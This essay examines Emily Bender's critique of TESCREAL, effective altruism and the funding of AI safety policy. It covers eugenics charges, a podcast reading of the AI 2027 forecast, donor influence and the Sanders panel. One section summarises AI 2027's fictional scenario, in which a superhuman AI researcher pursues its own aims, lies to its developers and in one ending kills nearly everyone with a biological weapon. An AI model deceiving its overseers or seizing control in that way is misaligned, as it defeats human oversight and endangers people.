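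But we can't show that a present-day claim is false by tracing its ancestry. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who developed the statistics of correlation, were both eugenicists, and scientists have rightly kept correlation. A bad ancestry does justify looking for bad assumptions that may have survived. One candidate is the idea that intelligence is a single quantity by which people, and then machines, can be ranked. Hanna gave an example on *The Vocal Fries*. An early version of the "sparks" paper on GPT-4 took its definition of intelligence from a 1994 statement by the psychologist Linda Gottfredson, who has defended claims of racial differences in intelligence. That is a real inheritance, but Microsoft researchers wrote the paper, so it is better evidence about AI research than about effective altruism. A warning that a machine may learn to hack power stations also doesn't depend on ranking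 people.

The charge of eugenics also depends on what the word covers. David Manheim, a policy researcher sympathetic to effective altruism, disputes the charges of both eugenics and racism. A defender can say that forced sterilisation was wrong because it was forced, whereas transhumanists want adults to choose enhancements for themselves. Torres calls this "liberal eugenics" and doubts that it would stay liberal. Those doubts are reasonable, since parents who can select embryos may come under pressure to do so, and disabled people may become less welcome. But someone who buys malaria nets isn't practising either kind of eugenics. When critics apply the word to all seven movements, they associate people whose views have nothing to do with heredity with forced sterilisation.

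As evidence of racism, Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics* quotes a 1996 email to the Extropians' mailing list in which Bostrom, then a student, wrote that black people were less intelligent than white people and that he liked that sentence. He apologised for the email and repudiated it in 2023. Torres adds that several leading longtermists have approvingly cited Charles Murray, who is known for his claims about race and IQ. Peter Singer, the philosopher who did most to inspire effective altruism, defended infanticide for some disabled babies in the 1980s.

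These people are central to their movements, so citing their views can't be dismissed as guilt by association. But Torres has described the first article in the series as a catalogue of the "more egregious and shocking instances", which can't show how common such views are. That would take a survey comparing effective altruists or rationalists with, say, other philosophers or programmers. Which group each person represents also matters. Bostrom's email is evidence about the Extropians of 1996, but only weak evidence about a nurse who gives a tenth of her salary to a malaria charity.

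Torres's other moral argument, which doesn't depend on the charge of bigotry, is that a promised paradise is dangerous when its believers also think that ends justify means. Torres reached this conclusion after reading about utopian movements that turned violent, and left longtermism partly because of it. Brennan answers that Torres makes too much of thought experiments, which ethicists of every school use to test their principles, and that the conduct Torres objects to is mostly fundraising, lobbying and advice on talking to journalists. Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud is a harder case, though Brennan says that effective altruists universally condemned it. Torres has identified a real hazard, and one enormous fraud is a reason to take it seriously, but it doesn't show that the movements as a whole are heading toward atrocity.

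Brennan then criticizes Torres's own proposal "to slow down or completely halt further technological innovation" and asks what would become of premature babies who need machines to breathe. It's a good question for Torres, but longtermism could be dangerous even if Torres's alternative were worse.

Ahmed and colleagues look beyond the movements' ancestry. They draw on the theorist Sylvia Wynter to argue that the humanity these movements promise to liberate doesn't really include Black and other marginalised people. Asking who is included is better than asking who coined "transhumanism", because researchers can check whom safety work protects and who has a say in it.

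### What Bender adds to it

Bender endorses and repeats the argument but has done little to defend it. Her 2026 encyclopedia article gives it one paragraph, in a section on AI as an ideology. She writes that Gebru and Torres trace the lineages of these ideologies "through close examination of primary texts", including their roots in eugenics. She also says, without qualification, that the ideologies rank people by inherited intelligence, disregard the intrinsic value of those who rank low, and treat present suffering as immaterial compared with a vast simulated population. She cites none of the replies, although Brennan's had been out for about two years. Her list of the movements also omits cosmism, the C in the acronym.

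The encyclopedia article's claim about intrinsic value is both its most serious and its least accurate. Most effective altruists count everyone's welfare equally, whatever their intelligence, and many extend the same concern to chickens. The problem with longtermist arithmetic is that the interests of future people can outweigh those of anyone alive today, however intelligent.

Bender was equally confident when speaking on *The Vocal Fries*, where she called the paper "essential reading" and said she often gives it to students who are very excited about AI and asks them to read it before they talk. When one of the presenters asked how AI was connected with eugenics, she answered "Deep" and passed the question to Hanna, who described the history of IQ tests and sterilisation.

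Later in the interview Bender explained why people who expect AI to take everyone's jobs might also want more babies. She recalled that somebody, perhaps Bostrom, had said a child in a rich country was more likely to help bring about the singularity, so the welfare of people elsewhere didn't matter. She was probably thinking of Nick Beckstead, whose 2013 dissertation suggested that saving a life in a rich country might be substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because people in rich countries are more productive and innovative. That conclusion is ugly and critics are right to quote it, but Beckstead wasn't writing about the singularity, and he didn't say that people in poor countries don't matter.

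In a related passage of *The AI Con*, quoted in The Yak Occidental's *Best Of Emily M. Bender and Alex Hanna's "The AI Con"* (2026), Bender and Hanna write that Stanford's first president was a strident eugenicist. They write that he recruited Lewis Terman, who adapted Binet's test to promote a racial hierarchy, and that some of today's "kingmakers" in Silicon Valley have funded eugenicist thinkers. However, the passage is about Stanford and wealthy people in Silicon Valley, and effective altruism began in Oxford.

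Gebru and Hanna hosted the podcast's 1 April 2024 discussion of Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" without Bender, though listeners might attribute it to her. Gebru opened by saying that she was not Emily Bender. She matched the manifesto's talk of boundless growth to the extropians and its talk of descendants living in the stars to the cosmists. The fit is good, and Torres writes in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that Andreessen once called himself a "TESCREAList". The hosts had weaker grounds for hearing a racist "replacement theory" in his remark that developed societies are depopulating, since he added that this was happening "across cultures".

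### The *AI 2027* episode

Bender uses the label most fully in the episode of 21 April 2025, in which she and Hanna read through *AI 2027*. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote this forecast with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the rationalist blogger Scott Alexander, and published it earlier that month. It is a story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up its own research. China steals one of the company's models. By September 2027 OpenBrain has a superhuman AI researcher, which shows signs of pursuing its own aims, and an oversight committee votes six to four to keep using it. In one ending, the race continues and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, the company slows down, catches the model lying and builds a safer one.

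The authors gave this pace as roughly their median guess and said that events could plausibly go five times slower or faster, which makes the forecast much less precise than the title suggests. Bender read that caveat aloud.

Hanna introduced the authors as people connected with LessWrong. She mocked rationalists for using invented numbers in their reasoning about probability, and noted that Alexander linked to Richard Hanania, whom she called a "race science eugenicist". "They all kind of hang together, right?" she asked. Bender replied, "They're TESCREALists. We should not be surprised," and added that the AI in the story was one too.

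The label fairly describes the authors' background in rationalism, and Larsen had worked at Yudkowsky's institute. But neither host showed that the five authors hold the other views in the bundle, and a link to Hanania has no bearing on whether AI can automate research. When Bender says "we should not be surprised", she explains the forecast by the authors' membership of a group, although they had published reasons that she could have examined.

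Bender also discussed the AI in the story, which accepts a delay of a few years in colonising space because it loses only a tiny sliver of the "light cone". She took this as proof that the authors expect a superintelligence to reach their own conclusions. But she wrongly explained the light cone as something that grows as humanity multiplies. In physics, it is the region that a signal travelling no faster than light can reach, and the longer a civilisation waits, the less of the universe it can ever get to. A machine that wants resources for any purpose would weigh even a small loss of this kind, whether or not it was a longtermist. Bender and Hanna did find one passage that shows the authors' own philosophy. The AI kills humanity and stores copies of its victims' brains, and a footnote suggests that arguably only a few people "actually died", which few readers who aren't transhumanists would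 find plausible.

Several of Bender's objections have nothing to do with TESCREAL. She noticed that the story's president is a "he" who calmly defers to his advisers. In April 2025 that could only mean Donald Trump, and it didn't sound like him. She and Hanna both found the treatment of China Sinophobic, and Bender thought the footnotes explaining that spies might be acting under coercion were there to cover this up. She also attacked a note inviting readers to replace "understands" with "behaves as if it understands". She considers the difference essential because people read text differently when they know it is synthetic. She is right about readers, but a company whose network an AI agent has broken into would have the same problem whichever wording was used.

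Bender also said that AI 2027 confuses the syntax of programming languages with software engineering, which involves design and testing. Her criticism looked stronger in 2025 than it does now, because OpenAI's research agents have made progress since then. The story places the arrival of a superhuman researcher in September 2027, so its main prediction remains open.

Hanna, who has studied protest, made the best criticisms of the forecast's politics. The authors imagined a march of 10,000 people against AI in Washington as a major event, but protests there against the Iraq war drew about 300,000. She relayed a listener's observation that the word "union" never appears, and said that the people in the story behave like background characters in a game. These are good reasons to doubt the forecast's account of how society would respond, and they don't depend on the authors' familiarity with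 LessWrong.

At the end of the episode, Bender said that serious AI researchers "need to be shunning these people hard". In July 2026, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), Larsen and his co-authors called for an international deal and a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, so that superintelligence would take perhaps a decade to develop instead of a year. They listed concentrated power, mass unemployment and loss of control among the dangers. Bender would reject the premise that superintelligence is coming, but she has also warned about the concentration of power and the out-of-control race. Shunning Larsen and his co-authors would mean turning away people who want to slow that race down.

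## Does effective altruist money steer AI safety and policy, as she says?

Bender's advice to shun these people rests partly on her view of who pays them. The charge is that a few rich donors pay for much of AI safety research, that their money determines which harms researchers study, and that it buys influence over lawmakers. Each claim could be true without the others. Gebru set out the first two, a guest on the podcast set out most of the third, and Bender has mainly endorsed their claims.

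### Gebru's case against the donors

Gebru published *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* in Wired on 30 November 2022, less than three weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy. She named seven billionaires who had committed large sums to preventing an AI apocalypse, including Elon Musk, Moskovitz, Bankman-Fried and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. "Research priorities follow the funding," she wrote. Effective altruists paid for recruitment at elite universities, and their careers service, 80,000 Hours, listed AI safety research and AI governance as its top two careers. The Future Fund was sponsoring a safety workshop at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, which advertised $100,000 in best-paper awards, an amount Gebru had never seen in any academic discipline.

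Gebru also argued that the money had made AI more dangerous. Musk, the investor Peter Thiel and others founded OpenAI in 2015 with $1 billion in pledges, and its GPT-3 model set off a race to build larger ones. Former OpenAI staff then founded Anthropic, which raised $704 million, mostly from Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried. She preferred projects like Te Hiku Media, which builds language technology for te reo Māori under a licence meant to ensure that Māori benefit first from their own data.

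She was right about Anthropic, in which FTX alone invested about $500 million. Her evidence on OpenAI was weaker. Musk and Thiel had each spoken at an effective altruism conference, but that doesn't make them effective altruists. She could have cited Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017, which came with a board seat. OpenAI later said it had received less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors, so the grant was roughly a fifth of all its donations. But Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, after which OpenAI no longer needed donations.

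Someone who reposted the article on the Effective Altruism Forum proposed a database of "misinformation" about the movement. One reader thought that would be a waste of time. Another said Gebru was wrong to think that financial interests had captured effective altruism, but that the best way to disprove it was to work on the harms she described, such as the exploitation of data workers.

### Who pays for what

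The first part of the charge is largely true. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave roughly $840 million in 2025, according to figures Jacob Davis took from a public grants database for Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026). Nearly $490 million (58%) went to "long-term and existential risk", and about $150 million to global health and development. Davis says the larger sum went overwhelmingly to AI safety. The category also covers other dangers, such as pandemics, so $490 million is an upper limit for the AI safety part of it.

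These are some of the main gifts and pledges on each side:

| Donor | Recipient or purpose | Amount | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Future of Life Institute | $10 million | 2015 |
| Open Philanthropy | Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown University | $55 million | 2019 |
| Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of Ethereum | Future of Life Institute | about $665 million in cryptocurrency | 2021 |
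| Ford, MacArthur and other foundations | DAIR, at its launch | $3.7 million | 2021 |
| Coefficient Giving | Long-term and existential risk | nearly $490 million | 2025 |
| Ten foundations | Humanity AI, a programme on AI and society | $500 million over five years | 2025 (pledge) |

Musk's money drew most of the attention when the institute published the pause letter in 2023, partly because the European Union's lobbying register listed the Musk Foundation as the institute's main funder. Buterin's gift was more than sixty times as large as Musk's 2015 gift.

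DAIR's launch money comes to less than 1% of what Coefficient spent on long-term risks in 2025, but the overall funding gap between AI ethics and AI safety is smaller than that. Humanity AI promises about $100 million a year, although some of it will go to education and the arts, and universities pay many AI ethics researchers. Safety research also has other sources of money. The British government put £100 million into the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, and AI companies employ many safety researchers. Independent safety groups still depend heavily on a few donors, since they can't easily seek money from a company they are criticising.

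AI ethics research depends on rich donors too. DAIR's first funders included the Kapor Center, whose money comes from a software fortune, and George Soros's Open Society Foundations. This funding doesn't justify dismissing DAIR's research. A funder's motive is a reason to check a study's methods more carefully, but it can't show that the result is false.

### Does the money decide which harms researchers study?

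Effective altruist money obviously steers AI safety and policy to some extent. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million for technical safety research in 21 areas it had chosen, which gave researchers who wanted funding an incentive to work in one of them. Any large grant programme creates this kind of incentive. To judge the stronger claim, that this money drew researchers away from studying discrimination or labour exploitation, we would need to know what they would have studied otherwise.

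Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller's *Mind the Gap!* (2025) is the best available evidence on how far apart the fields of AI safety and AI ethics are. They analysed 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve major machine learning and language processing conferences between 2020 and 2025, and mapped who had written papers together. More than 80% of collaborations were within one field. About 5% of the papers accounted for over 85% of the links between the two fields, and removing a small number of these connecting points from the network sharply increased the separation.

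Some of this separation would occur by chance. If the two communities were equally large and people chose co-authors at random, half of all collaborations would be within a single community. If one were four times as large as the other, the share would be 68% (0.8² + 0.2²). So "more than 80%" is a real divide, but how wide it is depends on the sizes of the groups. The study also doesn't show that money caused the divide. Researchers also choose co-authors who share their training and their views on what matters, and Bender's disagreement with safety researchers is not about grants.

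Davis has a better argument about the effects of the money. He points out that several kinds of safety research, including training models on human feedback, made AI systems more capable and therefore more profitable. Effective altruists have made the same criticism. He is less convincing when he infers from Anthropic's stock market value that AI safety is no longer short of money. People who buy Anthropic's shares are mostly paying for its products.

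### The Sanders panel

The charge about lawmakers comes from the podcast of 4 May 2026. Bender, Hanna and their guest, Nathalie Maréchal, watched clips of a panel that Senator Bernie Sanders had held the week before. Sanders compared AI to a runaway train without brakes and wanted a pause in its development. Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, said that a visit to the zoo shows what happens to the less intelligent species. Krueger expected people to lose their relevance, then their power and finally the resources they need to live, much as other species have lost their habitats to us. Zeng Yi, one of two Chinese panellists, disagreed and hoped that a superintelligence could be altruistic and live alongside humans and animals. Bender liked his wish for people to be more compassionate until Maréchal interpreted its purpose as producing better training data.

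Maréchal, who works on technology policy in Washington, thought Sanders had fallen for the idea that "the enemy of my enemy is my friend". Effective altruists were fighting the "tech right", the investors and executives allied with Donald Trump, so progressives took them for allies, she said. Their heavy spending on congressional primaries, fellowships and think tanks also helped, in her view. Bender added that anyone who traced the money would see that "neither side" represented the interests of most people on the planet.

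But none of the three showed that money had influenced Sanders. Maréchal had asked around Washington and said nobody seemed to know why he had changed, only that he had become convinced. Bender suggested that he was drawn to being the hero who saves humanity. Sanders also still pursued his older causes. Maréchal had recently been impressed by a press conference he held with union leaders on AI and labour, and in December 2025 he had called for a national moratorium on new data centres.

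Sanders also asked for a treaty like those on nuclear weapons. Bender objects that an AI treaty would have to cover private companies, but nuclear treaties do too. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, international inspectors check privately owned reactors in most countries.

Hanna was rightly suspicious when Tegmark said that 95% of Americans opposed an uncontrolled race to superintelligence. He was probably thinking of a 2025 survey by his own institute, in which 5% of adults supported fast, unregulated development. Some of the other 95% may have had no opinion. Hanna then made a worse mistake, saying that AI investments make up 75% of the world economy. She may have had in mind a JPMorgan estimate that AI-related stocks had produced about 75% of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT appeared.

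### Fellowships, elections and laws

Good evidence supports what Maréchal said about fellowships and think tanks. In 2023, Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy funded, was paying the salaries of AI advisers in congressional offices and federal agencies. Open Philanthropy also gave the RAND Corporation more than $15 million that year for work on AI and biosecurity, while RAND staff were helping to draft President Biden's executive order on AI. Fellows don't have to share their funder's views, and Congress badly needs people who understand technology, but paying a senator's adviser still gives a donor access that groups such as tenants' associations lack.

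Election spending looks different, because the AI industry has spent heavily on the other side. Leading the Future, a political group funded by Andreessen's venture capital firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour regulating AI. Those are early figures, from before most of the year's campaigning, but they don't suggest that safety-minded donors were outspending everyone else. Industry money has also reached groups close to the Trump administration. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, reported that the directors of one, Innovation Council Action, include executives at the venture capital firm of David Sacks, Trump's former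 AI adviser. (Their publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, has itself taken money from effective altruist funders, which critics are entitled to point out.)

Effective altruist donors don't always get the results they pay for. In 2022 a group that Bankman-Fried funded spent more than $10 million supporting Carrick Flynn, an effective altruist who ran for Congress in Oregon on a platform of preventing pandemics. He lost the primary by a wide margin.

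Bender and Hanna returned to the subject on 16 November 2026, after midterm elections in which the Democrats did well and voters rejected data centres. According to the episode description of Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026), top Democrats responded by deepening their ties with the tech industry and "'AI safety' grifters". The title refers to the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which two Democratic and two Republican senators had introduced in September.

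BAAJA makes it harder to stop construction projects in court. As Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026) explains, opponents used to have six years to challenge a federal environmental review, and a judge who found a flaw could cancel the project's approval. They now have 150 days, only people who commented during the official consultation can sue, and a judge can only send the review back for correction. In return, federal regulators must make large data centres pay for their electricity and the grid upgrades they need. The office of Martin Heinrich, one of the Democratic sponsors, estimates that data centres could contribute about $55 billion to transmission costs over ten years, about $35 billion more than under current policy (Edwards, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*, 2026).

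The episode's reading list includes AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026), which calls the bill a "backdoor bailout" of the AI industry and says it takes away some of the few powers that states, towns and tribes have over Big Tech. In Chow's *Congress’s Permitting Bill Is a ‘Massive Giveaway’* (2026), environmentalists said the bill would help companies build gas-powered data centres. The climate group Evergreen Action denied that it was a "pro data center bill" in *BAAJA Is a Clean Energy Affordability Bill* (2026). The Senate passed the bill three days after the recording, by 62 votes to 33, with 15 Democrats in favour, and Trump signed it on 3 December.

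The critics of BAAJA have a reasonable case, since a developer in a hurry may well gain more from faster approval than it loses in grid charges. But the bill is poor evidence that effective altruist money steers policy, because the supporters' letter on the episode's reading list comes from the Chamber of Progress, a tech industry lobby group, and people who fear superintelligence have good reason to want data centres built more slowly. Calling safety advocates "grifters" also implies that they don't believe what they say, which would need separate evidence.

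### Anthropic's awkward position

Anthropic is the critics' best example, because those who warn about AI, those who fund safety work and those who stand to profit from AI overlap there. Open Philanthropy disclosed on the page for its 2017 grant to OpenAI that its head, Holden Karnofsky, was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario, then an OpenAI researcher. Disclosing these ties was better than hiding them, but it didn't remove the conflict of interest. The Amodeis went on to lead Anthropic, and Karnofsky joined the company in 2025.

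The sums are now far larger. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #195*), at a valuation that Jacobin puts at around $1.5 trillion. Its founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, and many early employees have ties to effective altruism. Gifts worth 1% of the company would give effective altruist causes about $15 billion, roughly 18 times what Coefficient gave to all causes in 2025. Safety groups would then depend on a fortune made by building the technology they warn about. A group that expected such a gift might hesitate to call for a halt to Anthropic's work, even if nobody asked it to keep quiet. Anthropic's election spending raises a similar problem, since strict rules could both protect the public and hold back its competitors.

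Safety groups have also clashed with AI companies, so none of this makes them a front for the industry. In 2024 the Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised it, partly to find out who funded them.

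### Can the two camps work together?

Some progressives in Washington want to work with people who fear that AI will cause extinction. Maréchal said on the Sanders episode that colleagues had told her to do so, because the same policies would reduce both that risk and the harm AI does today. She answered that this was impossible, since the risk of extinction "is made up". That doesn't follow, because a law that makes companies report accidents and protects employees who speak out will help people whom AI harms today even if one group of its supporters is completely wrong about the future.

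Hanna's more practical objection was that SB 1047 had crowded out laws on discrimination, labour protections and transparency. In the same legislative session, a bill against discrimination by automated systems failed, but California passed a law requiring developers to publish information about their training data, one of the things Bender and her co-authors had asked for in 2023. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported SB 1047, although its members were more worried about digital copies of themselves than about rogue superintelligence.

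Bender is wary of compromise in general. *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”* (Bender and Muldowney, 2026), a newsletter post from August 2026, is about people who admit that AI does harm but want to leave room for "responsible" use. It isn't about effective altruists. Bender and Muldowney call this middle ground "untenable" and list six habits of people who occupy it. Some take criticism of the technology as criticism of themselves, for instance, or accuse critics of hypocrisy for flying and eating meat. Others claim that they personally know how to use AI safely, and Bender and Muldowney ask how they could know that. Bender (2026) announced the piece as a guide towards "firm 'AI' resistance".

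Bender and Muldowney's main practical advice is to stop treating "AI" as one thing. A historian, for example, can use software that reads scanned documents without defending chatbots. This is sensible advice, and a good reply to some people who cite scientific successes of "AI" to defend everything sold under that name. It doesn't answer someone who cites the Navier–Stokes proof, because the agents that found it use the same kind of technology as the chatbots. Bender and Muldowney also treat the warning that a hard line will put people off as a way of saying "This makes me uncomfortable". Sometimes it may be, but whether a hard line wins people over is a factual question that the speaker's discomfort doesn't settle.

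The difference in money gives AI ethics groups a better reason to be cautious about alliances. A coalition partner that can pay for lobbyists, polling and congressional fellows will probably have the most say over what goes into the bill. An organisation as small as DAIR would do well to agree on the text before giving its public support.
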